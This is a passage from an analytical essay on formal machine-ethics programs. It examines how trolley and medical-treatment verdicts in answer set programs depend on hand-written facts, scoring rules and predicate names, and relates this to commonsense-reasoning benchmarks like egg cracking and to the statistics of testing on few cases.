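Pushing is now undesirable in itself, and the rule about the nature of the act forbids it, whatever the train does afterwards. The trolley verdict stays the same, but there is now a second reason for it. If someone also deletes the train's removal, pushing remains impermissible, even if the main track is empty and the push saves nobody.

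The original program has no such line because its authors hold that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong but "the act of pushing alone is not", unlike stealing and lying. They give no argument for this contrast. Many people would say that shoving a stranger already wrongs him, even if he lands unhurt. Whether pushing is wrong in itself is an ethical question, and the authors answer it by leaving an entry out of the program's list of what pushing does.

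The paper's own example of stealing also shows a loophole in the rule. The rule forbids an act only if it is neither desirable nor indifferent, and an act is desirable if it makes any right true. If a programmer lists property as a right and writes that stealing a bicycle ends the owner's possession and begins the thief's, stealing is both undesirable and desirable, so the rule does not forbid it. If the programmer writes only that the owner loses possession, the program forbids the theft.

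One added effect can reverse the verdict on the switch as well. Most people would accept that whoever throws the switch kills the man on the side track, and an author could write this directly:

```
effect(switch, neg(alive(group2))).
```

Throwing the switch now directly ends a right, so the program forbids it as bad in itself, however many lives it saves. Sarmiento and colleagues, who include two of the 2015 paper's three authors, warn against writing the story this way. They point out that some other trolley programs make the deaths direct effects of the acts, which in some way equates pulling the lever with shooting someone. They attribute this equation to the formalization and argue that the lever should affect only the trolley's movement, with the deaths following through a causal chain.

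Their advice gives better results for the trolley, but it doesn't provide a neutral way to divide acts from consequences. An author could also say that pulling a trigger only puts a bullet in flight, and make the bullet's arrival an event that happens by itself. By the same rule, shooting someone would then be indifferent in itself. In these programs, whether an act is bad in itself depends on how finely the author divides the story into events, and authors who divide it well are relying on a view about which acts are killings.

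#### Adding waiting

The 2015 program leaves out the bystander's option of doing nothing. Its choice rule lists pushing and switching and requires exactly one of them:

```
1 { occurs(push(group3, main(2)), 0) ; occurs(switch, 0) } 1.
```

If someone adds a third act, `wait`, with no preconditions and no effects, it is always possible, and it is indifferent because it affects no right. The train runs down the main track and kills the five, but the program finds no chain of effects that links waiting to the crash. No rule forbids waiting, so the program has two answer sets, one in which the agent throws the switch and one in which the agent waits. Replacing the first `1` in the choice rule with `0` would also let the agent do nothing.

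This result is defensible because the Doctrine of Double Effect determines which acts are permissible, not which of them an agent should choose, and many people who accept throwing the switch would not call it a duty. But it changes what one can conclude from the original program. Berreby and colleagues present their single answer set as the choice to throw the switch, consistent with experimental findings. The findings they cite are that people consider the act admissible, which the program does derive. Switching is the *only* answer because the list of acts left the agent no other permissible option.

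The list is also why the program fails when the head counts are reversed. If waiting is available, that version has exactly one answer set, in which the agent waits, as one would hope.

The program permits waiting regardless of how many people are on either track. It would do so even if five thousand people were on the main track, or if the side track were empty and throwing the switch would harm no one. To encode the view that a bystander who lets five people die has done wrong, someone would have to give waiting some effects or add a rule about failing to act.

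### What the separation achieves

The program improves on the 2007 one because the same 22 statements cover both the switch and the footbridge cases, and none of them describes a killing as intentional. The solver uses the onlooker's position, the train's path and the effect of a crash on the train to derive that the onlooker's death is a means to an end.

The verdict also changes with the facts, as it should. Pushing the onlooker onto section 1 or section 3 gets the same verdict as pushing him onto section 2, because each section lies between the train and the five people. If he lands on section 0, which the train has already left, there is no crash and the program permits the push. Someone using the 2015 program only has to say where people are, whereas the 2007 work required deciding how to label the killing in each kind of story.

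Each statement in the world model is also free of ethics when read alone. A sentence about which section the train occupies expresses no moral opinion, and two careful observers would write the same one. But ethics affects which statements are selected and how they fit together. Berreby and colleagues explain that they organized people into numbered groups because the doctrine's proportionality condition requires comparing effects, so the ethical rules had already shaped the supposedly ethics-free layer. They add that one can measure effects in many ways, by quality as well as quantity, and that they chose to count people.

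Priorities between events can affect the verdict as much as effects do, even though they look like physics. In the published answer set for the switch, the train runs along the main track in the same time step in which the agent diverts it, so at time 1 it is on both section 0 of the side track and section 1 of the main track. The answer set records that some other event overtakes its further progress along the main track. No crash is possible at that moment, so the printed priority of crashing over running cannot be responsible. The complete program must contain another priority, presumably one that favours running along the side track.

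Without that extra priority, the train continues down both tracks and kills all six people at time 4. The program would still permit throwing the switch, because the act would no longer prevent anything and the rules about mixed acts would not apply. In the French article, Berreby and colleagues explicitly require whoever writes the domain to state which event has priority wherever two incompatible events could be possible at once.

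The world model also leaves out people's weight, which the 2007 program did not. A crash has the same effects whoever the train hits, so a child pushed from the bridge would stop the train just as a heavy man would. This does not affect the standard footbridge case, in which the story guarantees that the man's body will stop the trolley. But to test a case about pushing a light man, an author would have to rewrite the effects of a crash rather than just change a fact about one person.

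The list of rights belongs in the ethical layer, where Berreby and colleagues openly place it, so it is no objection to separating facts from ethics, though the verdict depends entirely on it. They do not print the list, but it has to include being alive, because otherwise no crash would be undesirable and the program would permit both pushing and switching. Someone has to specify what counts as a harm before the rules can determine how harms combine.

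The list of acts is harder to place in either layer. The printed program puts it in the section on ethical choice, as a technical device for generating histories, but it is neither a moral principle nor a statement about the railway. It also assumes that the agent could do only these two things. A real bystander might shout a warning, and then no one would have to die. The French article treats the set of acts under consideration as an input to the model, which at least lets readers find this assumption.

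Sarmiento and colleagues argue that in machine ethics, formalizing the problem is as complex as formalizing the moral principle. In their example, an agent deciding whether to make a vaccine compulsory at first faces a conflict between personal liberty and collective safety. The problem changes if a significant part of the population is allergic to the vaccine, and changes again if most of the allergic people belong to one gender or ethnic group. A programmer could leave out the allergy without writing anything false or unethical, and the solver would still apply the principle correctly to the facts it had.

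Later versions of the program still require someone to write the events, preconditions, effects, priorities and initial situation. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) generates the causal effects of failing to act by reversing those of the act, so waiting can now have consequences. The 2022 system of Sarmiento and colleagues handles harms with several sufficient causes, such as two factories that each pollute a lake enough to cut off a village's water. Its definition of a problem also requires the conditions that trigger each event.

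## The 2017 medical program in which a change of values reverses verdicts

The 2015 trolley program used a fixed list of rights to determine which events were harms. In 2017 Berreby and colleagues wrote a medical program and published its verdicts under two different sets of valuations, keeping the facts of the story and the ethical principles the same. In the story, a doctor has to choose among three dangerous treatments. When the doctor's idea of the good changes from helpfulness to respect for the right to life, act utilitarianism stops recommending the treatment that cures the most patients and recommends the one that cures the fewest.

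### Four models

The program has four parts, called models. The action model holds the initial situation and the domain axioms, and uses the event calculus to derive what happens. It simulates each available act separately so that later rules can compare the results. The causal model uses the history of each simulation to derive which events were consequences of the act. Together, these two models correspond to the ethics-free layer of the 2015 program.

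The model of the Good scores events. Whoever writes it lists the rights or values that matter and gives each one a weight. For each effect of an event, the model multiplies the number of people affected by their weight and by the weight of the right or value at stake. The event's score is the total for its good effects minus the total for its bad ones.

The model of the Right contains the principles that produce verdicts. The 2017 paper programs eight of them:

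- *Purely bad acts*: an act is impermissible if it has a bad consequence and no good one.
- *Least bad consequence*: an act is impermissible if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of another available act.
- *Benefits versus costs*: an act is impermissible if the scores of its consequences add up to less than zero.
- *Act utilitarianism*: an act is impermissible if another available act has a higher total.
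- *Rule utilitarianism*: the program adds up the totals of all acts that fall under the same rule, and forbids every one of them if the sum is negative.
- *Code of conduct*: an act is impermissible if it causes a killing.
- *Kant's Formula of the End in Itself*, which forbids treating people merely as means: an act is impermissible if it causes an event that involves people and is not one of the act's aims.
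- *Doctrine of Double Effect*: much as in the 2015 program, with benefits versus costs as the test of proportion.

### Three treatments and two ideas of the good

The disease in the story is harrowing and difficult to live with. The doctor simulates giving each treatment to 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
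| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of Gamma's fifty cures depend on organs from the thirty patients who die. The program represents this with a line stating that killing a number of patients in the Gamma group has a positive impact on the same number of others, which leads to their cure. It does not represent organs or surgery.

In the first run, the only thing that matters is a value called helpfulness. Curing patients displays helpfulness, killing them displays its opposite, and leaving them unchanged does neither. In the second run, the only thing that matters is a right to life, which killing violates. All weights are 1. The table gives the published verdicts, with "yes" for permissible and the changed verdicts in bold:

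| Principle | Alpha, helpfulness | Beta, helpfulness | Gamma, helpfulness | Alpha, right to life | Beta, right to life | Gamma, right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely bad acts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Least bad consequence | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Benefits versus costs | no | yes | yes | **yes** | yes | yes |
| Act utilitarianism | no | no | yes | **yes** | no | **no** |
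| Rule utilitarianism | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Code of conduct | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Kant's formula | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Double Effect | no | yes | no | **yes** | yes | no |

Four of the 24 verdicts change. Three concern Alpha, which goes from failing three principles to passing them. The fourth is act utilitarianism's verdict on Gamma.

### Counting an unchanged patient as a good result

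The paper does not print the scores behind these verdicts, but they follow from its rules. With helpfulness, each cure adds one point and each death subtracts one, so Alpha scores -5, Beta 5 and Gamma 20. For rights, the program uses two different rules, shown here with longer variable names, in which N is the number of people an event involves:

```
bad(Event, N, Right)  :- right(Right), effect(Event, involves(N)),
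                         effect(Event, neg(Right)).
good(Event, N, Right) :- right(Right), effect(Event, involves(N)),
                         not effect(Event, neg(Right)).
```

Under the second rule, any event that involves people and does not violate a right counts as good for that right. Leaving a patient sick does not violate the right to life, so it adds a point, just as a cure does. The second column of scores below results from this rule, and the last two columns show how changing the rule affects the scores.

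| Treatment | Helpfulness | Right to life, as printed | Right to life, unchanged patients neutral | Right to life, second rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 - 20 = -5 | 15 + 65 - 20 = 60 | -5 | -20 |
| Beta | 30 - 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 - 25 = 50 | 5 | -25 |
| Gamma | 50 - 30 = 20 | 50 + 20 - 30 = 40 | 20 | -30 |

If the rule made an exception for unchanged patients, the scores and all four verdicts would return to those for helpfulness. The reversal therefore depends on how the program handles unchanged patients, and Alpha gains the most because it leaves the most people sick.

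In the program as printed, each patient who dies counts as minus one and every other patient as plus one. A treatment's score is therefore 100 minus twice the number of deaths, and the number of cures doesn't affect it. A drug that killed 20 patients and cured nobody would score 60, the same as Alpha, and the Doctrine of Double Effect would permit it. The ban on purely bad acts would permit it too, because leaving 80 people sick counts as a good consequence. If the doctor could also withhold treatment, leaving all 100 patients unchanged would score 100, and act utilitarianism would forbid all three treatments.

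Berreby and colleagues defend the rule by a principle of excluded middle. They argue that an event involving people either negates a right or does not, so no such event is neutral towards rights. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A doctor who walks past a patient does not violate the patient's right to life, but few people would call that a benefit to be weighed against a death. By using "not", the rule counts the absence of a listed violation as a positive good, which is a moral claim about what rights are worth.

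If the second rule is deleted altogether, rather than changed to exempt unchanged patients, cures also stop counting, because curing the disease does not give anyone a life they lacked. Only deaths still count, so the scores are -20, -25 and -30. Alpha still ranks first under act utilitarianism, but the ban on purely bad acts, the benefits-versus-costs test and the Doctrine of Double Effect now forbid all three treatments.

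So the second rule explains why Alpha passes the tests that require a positive balance. Act utilitarianism favors Alpha under a weaker condition, that the scoring counts a cured patient and an unchanged one the same. This choice is defensible, since someone who cares only about the right to life might well choose the treatment with the fewest deaths.

Berreby and colleagues later withdrew the rule in their 2018 article in French. There, an event no longer counts as good for a right just because it does not violate that right. It must restore a condition that the right protects. They tested this version on the trolley problem and used values for the medical story, so they did not publish a revised table for the right to life.

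### Weights, groupings and a second value

The weights are also hand-written. Berreby and colleagues suggest that an author might give children more weight than adults, or treat harm to healthy people as worse than harm to declining patients, and they acknowledge that assigning such numbers is not trivial. In the 2018 version, they let the author weigh good and bad effects separately, because people often think doing harm is worse than failing to do good. They set both weights to 1 in the medical example.

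If an author accepts their reason and makes a death count twice as much as a cure, the scores become -25 for Alpha, -20 for Beta and -10 for Gamma. Benefits versus costs, rule utilitarianism and the Doctrine of Double Effect then forbid all three treatments, while act utilitarianism still selects Gamma. If a death counts more than three and a half times as much as a cure, act utilitarianism selects Alpha instead. Beta is not the best choice at any ratio. The story does not determine what the ratio should be.

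The 2018 article adds a second value, respect for the dead, which each transplant violates. This lowers Gamma's score from 20 to -10. Berreby and colleagues apply ten principles to the three treatments this time, and five of the 30 verdicts change. Gamma becomes impermissible under benefits versus costs, act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism. Beta becomes permissible under act utilitarianism because its score of 5 is now the highest.

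Beta also becomes impermissible under rule utilitarianism, although it involves no transplants. In the new version, the doctor considers two rules, one against supporting animal testing and one against using experimental treatments. Beta and Gamma fall under the second because both have been tested in animals and in clinical trials. Their combined score is now -5, so the program forbids both. The verdict on Beta depends on a line in the program that groups it with Gamma.

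Rule utilitarianism's verdict on Alpha depends on how treatments are grouped into rules. In the 2017 version, all three treatments fall under a single rule about "uncertain cures", whose total is 20, so Alpha is permitted despite its negative score. In the 2018 version, Alpha cures and kills the same number of people, but it has its own rule because it has not been tested on animals, and rule utilitarianism forbids it.

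The verdict also depends on how a program's author divides effects into events. The 2017 program treats the deaths from each treatment as one event, so Alpha's worst consequence is 20 deaths, Beta's is 25 and Gamma's is 30. The principle of the least bad consequence therefore permits only Alpha. The 2018 program divides the patients into groups of five and represents each group's death as a separate event. Every treatment then has the same worst consequence, the death of a group of five, so the principle permits all three. Berreby and colleagues point out this dependence and add a second version of the principle, which sums the harm before comparing treatments and again permits only Alpha.

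### A ban on an event called "kill"

Two principles reject every treatment whichever valuations the doctor adopts. Neither uses the scores. These are the rules, again with longer variable names:

```
imp(conduct, Act) :- act(Act), cons(Sim, Act, Time, kill(N, Group)).
imp(kant, Act)    :- act(Act), cons(Sim, Act, Time, Event),
                     not aim(Act, Event), effect(Event, involves(N)).
```

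Here `imp` means impermissible, and `cons` means that the event is a consequence of performing the act at the given time in the given simulation.

The rule in the code of conduct identifies an event by its name. If the patients' deaths in the world model were named `die` instead of `kill`, with the same causes and effects, the code would permit all three treatments, and the 21 verdicts of the other principles would stay the same. McDermott warned that a suggestive name can make a program look more capable than it is, but here the name also determines what the rule forbids.

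A programmer who writes the facts and the rule together would rename both. The danger is greater in a modular framework, where people are meant to combine a world model with principles written for other stories. For example, the 2018 article states the ban on killing in two ways. The first checks for an event named `kills`, and the second for any event that makes someone no longer alive. In the trolley story the deadly event is named `crash`, so the first version would permit both pushing the man and throwing the switch. Berreby and colleagues report only the second version for that story, and it forbids both acts.

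Looking for effects is more robust but still depends on vocabulary. In the 2018 medical model, each killing makes the fluent `dead` true and the fluent `alive` false. If the model included only the first effect, which seems to a human reader to state the whole fact, the ban would not detect any deaths.

The Kantian rule requires a list of aims. The doctor's only listed aim is to cure, so any other event that involves patients, including leaving someone unchanged, makes the treatment impermissible. A drug that cured 99 patients and did nothing for the last one would therefore violate Kant's formula, although the doctor would not have used that patient for anything.

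The rule can also permit what it should forbid. If the author adds killing and leaving patients unchanged to the aims of giving Gamma, every event that follows from the treatment is an aim, and the rule permits it. A doctor then violates the principle by killing patients unintentionally but not by setting out to kill them. The rule also gives the same verdict on all three treatments for the same reasons, even though only Gamma uses some patients' bodies as a means of curing others.

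The paper presents the rules as one of many possible translations of the philosophical principles. The 2018 version improves the Kantian rule by restricting it to bad effects, so leaving a patient unchanged no longer makes a treatment impermissible, but it keeps the exemption for intended harm.

### A misspelled principle

The Doctrine of Double Effect borrows its test of proportion from the principle of benefits versus costs. That principle marks an act that fails it as `imp(benCosts,A)`. The printed rule for Double Effect refers to it by another name:

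```
imp(dde3,A) :- imp(benefitsCosts,A).
```

No printed rule concludes `imp(benefitsCosts,A)`, so this rule never applies. Read literally, the program implements the Doctrine of Double Effect without a test of proportion. It permits Alpha under helpfulness, even though Alpha kills more patients than it cures.

The published table forbids Alpha in that case, so the code that produced it must have differed from the code in the paper. Berreby and colleagues released their full source code for download, and the mismatch may just be an error in preparing the article. The 2018 version, which calls the principle `benC`, also contains the name `benefitsCosts`, and its published verdict again shows that the test of proportion worked.

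An ASP solver does not treat such a mismatch as an error. A condition that nothing can satisfy is legal, so the solver computes an answer set as usual. Whether it prints a message depends on its version. The 2017 paper uses the syntax of older tools, which printed a warning if no rule concluded a predicate with a given name and number of arguments. They would give no warning here, because only the label inside `imp` is wrong, and many rules conclude `imp` with two arguments.

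Newer versions of the solver clingo compare whole statements and should report that nothing defines `imp(benefitsCosts,A)`. They print this as information, not as an error, and stop printing such messages after 20, even if there are more problems.

Other mismatches would get past both versions. The 2018 article declares respect for the dead as a value under the name `respectTDead`, but the line about transplants refers to `respectDead`. Each statement is well formed and fits a condition in some rule, but the two never satisfy the same rule together, so the solver reports no problem. As printed, the new value would have no effect, and Gamma would keep its score of 20. The published verdicts did change, so Berreby and colleagues must have spelled the name consistently in the version they ran.

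These slips are ordinary, and a careful programmer can find them by testing the program on cases where the right answer is clear. They are worse here because acts are permissible by default, as in the bath example, so when a rule fails to apply, the program drops a prohibition without warning. To discover the missing test of proportion, a reader would have to work out what the verdict on Alpha should have been.

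### Why the authors changed the values on purpose

Berreby and colleagues recognised that the assessment depends on valuations, and they replaced helpfulness with the right to life to show how changing one module affects it. They claim as one advantage of the framework that a user can substitute one model, keep the others constant, and examine the result. In the 2007 trolley program, by contrast, the judgement that a killing was intentional was included among the rules for what happens in the story.

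Changing the values should also change some verdicts. A utilitarian who cares about curing disease and one who cares only about preventing deaths maximize different things, so a program that gave both the same advice in every case would fail to apply the values of at least one of them. The choice of principle matters even more. Berreby and colleagues observe that their ten principles produce every possible combination of verdicts on the three treatments except permitting Alpha and Gamma while forbidding Beta.

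Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) make a similar case for formalization in *Embedded Ethics*, which models utilitarian ethics, deontological ethics and the Doctrine of Double Effect and applies them to dilemmas. They acknowledge that calling a fact good or bad is still subjective when written in a formal language, but they argue that formalizing it makes it possible to identify where the subjectivity enters.

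This is a good defence of lines such as `value(helpfulness)`, which anyone can find and dispute. The defence is weaker for the rule that counts an unchanged patient as a good result, because that rule belongs to the general theory of rights, which users are meant to reuse across stories. Alpha gained 65 points for patients it did not help, but readers would have to reconstruct the scores to find this out. Someone who only compared the two published tables would reasonably conclude that the doctor's values had changed the verdicts. The modular design makes that comparison easy to run, but the user still has to know which lines to vary.

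### A Kantian logic that asks only for facts

Olson (2026) tries to avoid hand-written valuations. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, a formal system for Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim that one could will as a universal law. A maxim combines an act with its purpose. In this logic, a maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows from supposing that everyone who has the purpose performs the act and that the agent still acts on the maxim in that world. The contradiction typically arises because the act would no longer achieve its purpose.

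The system is not an answer set program, and its three demonstrations are written proofs. Olson claims that it can evaluate acts without built-in moral intuition if it has enough non-moral background knowledge. The user has to supply that knowledge for each case:

- To forbid a false promise made to get travel money, the proof assumes that somebody else also wants travel money, that a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones.
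- To forbid murdering a rival for a job, it assumes that murder secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer, and that another person wants to be hired over the murderer for the same job.
- To forbid never helping others for the sake of leisure, it assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can live without help from someone else. A general rule adds that an agent must be alive to will anything.

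Unlike a list of values, these assumptions don't classify anything as good or bad, but the verdicts still depend on them. If one deletes the assumption that somebody else wants the murderer's job, and nothing else in the background implies it, the contradiction disappears and the logic permits the murder. Olson calls the assumption strong and defends it by arguing that the murderer can never be certain that nobody else wants the job.

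The assumption about belief in promises is too strong in the other direction. As written, a single false promise anywhere stops everyone from believing any promise. If the background recorded one, as it would for any real society, promising could no longer bring in money, and the same reasoning would forbid an honest promise to repay a loan. Olson notes that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add ways of expressing "few" and "most".

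The user also has to word the maxim. In Olson's example, the murder is described as destroying a collection of cells, which is true but may make the maxim permissible. The paper cites philosophers who have studied the problem and acknowledges that choosing the right description probably still requires moral intuition and judgement. The logic may therefore reduce the need for people to encode their moral views without removing it.

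## The egg-cracking problem and what a small story can test

The people who wrote the trolley programs, the medical program and the Kantian logic also chose the stories they tested them on, so it is hard to tell how the programs would handle other people's stories. Researchers in commonsense reasoning, the branch of AI that tries to formalize everyday knowledge, faced the same difficulty in the 1990s. They used small stories, such as one about cracking an egg, but attached long lists of variants that a good solution also had to handle.

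### The egg and its variants

*Problem Page*, by Miller and Morgenstern, lists egg cracking among its challenge problems for commonsense reasoning. The computer scientist Ernest Davis contributed the problem in 1997. A cook strikes a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, holds it over the bowl and pulls the two halves of the shell apart. The contents fall in with the yolk unbroken, and the cook is left holding the shell. The task is to write down the knowledge that explains this outcome.

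In the vocabulary of the bath example, an author could write the single line `effect(crack_egg, egg_in_bowl).` and the program would predict the right result for the original story. Davis's variants show the weakness of this shortcut. The cook may bring the egg down very fast or very slowly, lay it in the bowl and press on it, or try to peel the cracked egg as if it were hard-boiled. The bowl may be smaller than the egg, upside down, or made of loose-leaf paper or soft clay. The cook may also try the procedure on a hard-boiled egg, a coconut or an M&M. The one-line program predicts that the egg ends up in the bowl every time, because its author included no facts about what a bowl does.

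Miller and Morgenstern ask that a solution handle a wide range of variants and that its core be reusable for other problems. They add that anyone who meets no difficulty should be suspicious of the result. Davis (1998) explains in *The Naive Physics Perplex* why variants matter. A programmer can prepare the plans and explanations for a limited class of cases in advance, or generate them with narrow techniques, so a correct answer to the original story is weak evidence of understanding.

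Vladimir Lifschitz published a solution in 1998, Leora Morgenstern in 2001 and Murray Shanahan in 2004, all using logics of action. Morgenstern axiomatized the proper procedure for cracking an egg and transferring its contents to a bowl. In her abstract, she calls the axiomatization "mid-sized". It is larger than that of a toy problem such as the Yale shooting scenario and much smaller than a comprehensive knowledge base such as CYC, a long-running project to encode common sense by hand. She chose this size to develop core theories that other problems could reuse.

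In *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, Shanahan used the event calculus. He complained that most logic-based AI research produces new logics and studies their properties, with little effort to show how to use them to formalize common sense. He also asked how a robot's interaction with the world might give the symbols in his axioms their meaning.

These solutions cover only part of the process. *Pouring Liquids* (Davis, 2010) describes the three papers as axiomatizing "various aspects" of cracking an egg. *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems* (Johnston and Williams, 2007) reports that Morgenstern herself reflected on the difficulty of describing in logic how liquid flows from an egg into a bowl. It also calls all three solutions brittle when the story changes.

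Johnston and Williams were promoting a rival method, so their judgement should be treated with some caution. Their system, Slick, replaces axioms about eggs with a rough physical simulation. An eggshell might consist of 60 particles and 90 bonds, and a crack is a set of broken bonds. This is an advantage for physical variants of the problem, because the user can change the speed of the blow or the material of the bowl by adjusting the starting conditions, without changing the simulation's physical laws.

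But the simulation they illustrate is of an eggshell dropped onto a table, and they give no variant-by-variant comparison with the logical solutions. They acknowledge that no standard quantitative measure exists for such a comparison. They also had to adjust the shell's rigidity and breaking point until it cracked as expected, which they found the most tedious part of the work. In Slick, someone still supplies the knowledge about eggshells by hand, partly as numbers.

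### How much to rewrite when the story changes

The variants test what John McCarthy called elaboration tolerance. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) defines it as the ability to accept changes to a representation of facts without starting over. The best elaborations only require adding sentences. Next best is changing a number, and then giving a predicate an extra argument. McCarthy calls editing existing formulas by hand "brain surgery".

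McCarthy's example is again the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-seat boat. The cannibals will eat the missionaries wherever the missionaries are outnumbered. The AI researcher Saul Amarel represented each state of the puzzle by three digits, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the crossing begins at 331 and ends at 000. A student can write a program to search the 32 possible combinations, but a programmer could also write one that just prints the answer. McCarthy observed that readers would rightly call this cheating, but that nobody can say clearly what counts as cheating when the program has to solve only one problem. He proposed requiring the program to solve a whole set of related problems using general knowledge about rivers and boats.

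McCarthy listed about twenty variants of the puzzle. In one, everybody has a hat and can swap it, which should make no difference. In others, there is an oar on each bank, only one missionary and one cannibal can row, there is a bridge, or three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him. Amarel's digits don't work for the last variant. They leave out the far bank, so a program has to calculate how many missionaries are there by subtracting from three. McCarthy pointed out that this subtraction assumes the total number of missionaries never changes, but a conversion adds one.

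The bath program from the start shows the difference between adding and rewriting. Suppose the bath has an overflow drain. An author can add two lines and leave every other line alone:

```
precondition(neg(drain), overflow).   % a drain prevents overflow
initially(drain).                     % this bath has one
```

The bath still fills but no longer overflows, and the floor stays dry. Without the second line, the program would behave as before, because negation as failure treats an unmentioned drain as absent. The event calculus handles this elaboration well.

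Now suppose that there is no drain, but a tray under the bath catches the water. The line `effect(overflow, floor_wet).` has no place for a condition, so the author has to rewrite it to account for the tray. The author may be tempted to keep the line and add another that makes the absence of a tray a precondition for overflowing. The floor stays dry, but the program now assumes that a bath with a tray under it cannot overflow. In a later variant about whether the overflow used up another patient's hot water, the program will give the wrong answer.

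McCarthy noticed that he had done something similar in one of his own variants, which makes one of the missionaries Jesus Christ so that four missionaries and four cannibals can cross. He added a sentence allowing Jesus to join any group able to cross. This gives the right answer, but he noted that it seems to be a cheat because the sentence contains nothing about walking on water. Counting the lines an author changes is not enough, because the changed lines also have to be true.

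Two programs can give the same answer for a story but different answers for its variants. In an example that McCarthy credits to Tom Costello, one version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle sets the boat's capacity at two, and another sets it at one less than the number of missionaries. With three missionaries, the two versions have the same solutions. With four missionaries and four cannibals, only the second version can be solved, because its boat holds three. Similarly, a program containing `wrongful(leave_tap_on).` gives the same answer as one that derives the wrong from a wet floor, but if someone adds a drain that keeps the floor dry, only the first program still classifies leaving the tap on as wrong.

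By this measure, the 2015 trolley program improves on the 2007 one, because a tester can change where the onlooker lands by editing one argument. But the variant in which the bystander hates the man on the side track would need a new ethical rule as well as a new fact.

One challenge problem on Miller and Morgenstern's list also tests what a program assumes about things nobody mentions. Alice and Bob plan a surprise birthday present for their sister Carol, two weeks ahead. The plan fails if Carol is in the room when they discuss it, and a solution has to predict this. Davis, who wrote the problem, counts it as a weakness if a theory lets a program infer that nothing else happens during the two weeks, or that Carol knows nothing at all. The event calculus normally assumes that no unlisted events occur. This may be harmless for a bath that takes a few minutes, but a moral decision about a patient's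 care can depend on two weeks in which many unlisted things happen.

### What follows from one solved story

A solver's verdict on a story shows that the verdict follows if the given facts and rules hold. A worked story can show that a formal language can express a principle. It can reveal a conflict, as when the reversed head counts left the 2015 program with no permissible act. It can show that two principles diverge, as the three medical treatments did. It can also refute a general claim, as the two descriptions of the same crash refuted the claim that the 2015 world model is free of ethics.

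None of these results depends on the story being typical or realistic, but a claim that a program will usually judge correctly does. The solver checks only whether the verdict follows from the program's facts and rules, not whether they match a real railway or hospital. So a correct derivation doesn't show whether the facts are right, how many other situations the program could represent, or how often it would judge them wrongly.

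Coverage is likely to be a problem. According to *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, time is the only domain where representing commonsense knowledge is close to solved. Much remains unknown about space, physics and folk psychology, and little is known about how to represent biology and social institutions. The event calculus handles time well, but stories about illness, consent and promises also require knowledge of biology and social institutions.

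Many systems in the machine ethics literature support only a conditional result. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) covers 49 papers describing 48 machines, selected by searching eight databases and following up related work. To qualify, a paper had to implement a system, describe one in enough detail for somebody to implement it, or present a language for ethical cases. The survey could therefore include a system that nobody had run, let alone tested on unfamiliar cases.

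### How little a few successes would prove

Suppose that a program does have some fixed rate of error, and that a tester draws cases at random from the situations in which people will use it. If the program fails in a proportion *p* of those situations, the probability that it gets *k* independent cases right is (1 - *p*)^*k*. After *k* successes and no failures, the tester can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 - *p*)^*k* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

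*p* = 1 - 0.05^(1/*k*)

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Cases drawn at random, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Two correct verdicts, say on the switch and the footbridge, would be compatible with a program that fails in three situations out of four. With six correct verdicts, one for each trolley story in the 2007 paper, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 39%. For larger samples of *k* cases, the bound is close to 3 divided by *k*, so halving it requires twice as many cases. These figures apply only when every verdict is correct, and one failure among 60 cases raises the bound from 5% to nearly 8%.

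Published test stories do not provide even these weak guarantees, because nobody drew them at random. Researchers picked stories whose popular verdicts they already knew, and they could have revised the program until it gave those verdicts. A program revised this way would almost certainly get every published story right, however often it failed on others.

Adding more stories of the same kind does not solve this problem. The formula assumes that each story succeeds or fails independently, given the overall failure rate. But sixty footbridge stories that all use the same line about crashes will tend to succeed or fail together, so they may provide little more information than one story.

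Testers also need a defined set of situations to sample from. For a program that advises on overflowing baths in one hospital, they could draw from the hospital's incident records. Nobody has a comparable list of all moral situations, so a failure rate for "ethical reasoning" in general has no clear meaning.

### The case for stipulated facts

Philosophers would object that this is the wrong demand to make of a trolley story. Thought experiments stipulate their facts on purpose. The footbridge story guarantees that the man's body will stop the trolley so that readers can set aside doubts about momentum and consider only whether it is wrong to use a person in this way. Someone who replies that a real trolley would probably roll over him has changed the subject. Controlled experiments similarly exclude most of what happens outside the laboratory.

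This is a good defence of using trolley stories to study a principle. A programmer who wants to find out what the Doctrine of Double Effect implies when a death is a means to a rescue may assume that the death is a means. But the defence doesn't justify using success on such a story as evidence that the program could advise a carer, who faces a real situation.

Stipulating a fact in English also leaves open how to write it in logic. Davis found an example in Patrick Hayes's discussion of an overflowing bath, part of the most famous early work on formalizing liquids. Hayes assumed that almost every event he needed occupied a fixed piece of space for a certain length of time. Water spilling over an edge does not fit this assumption, and Davis concluded that nobody could fill in the details of Hayes's analysis. He thinks readers, and probably Hayes, missed the gap because Hayes never stated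 in logic exactly which problem he was solving.

The same omission confused a later debate. Drew McDermott claimed that the bath examples needed nonmonotonic reasoning, while Hayes claimed that ordinary deduction was enough. Davis points out that without a precise statement of the problem, nobody can know which assumptions of the form "nothing else is relevant" belong to the story and which ones the program has to infer. Papers on ethics programs do better here when they print the whole narrative, since readers can then see what they stipulate.

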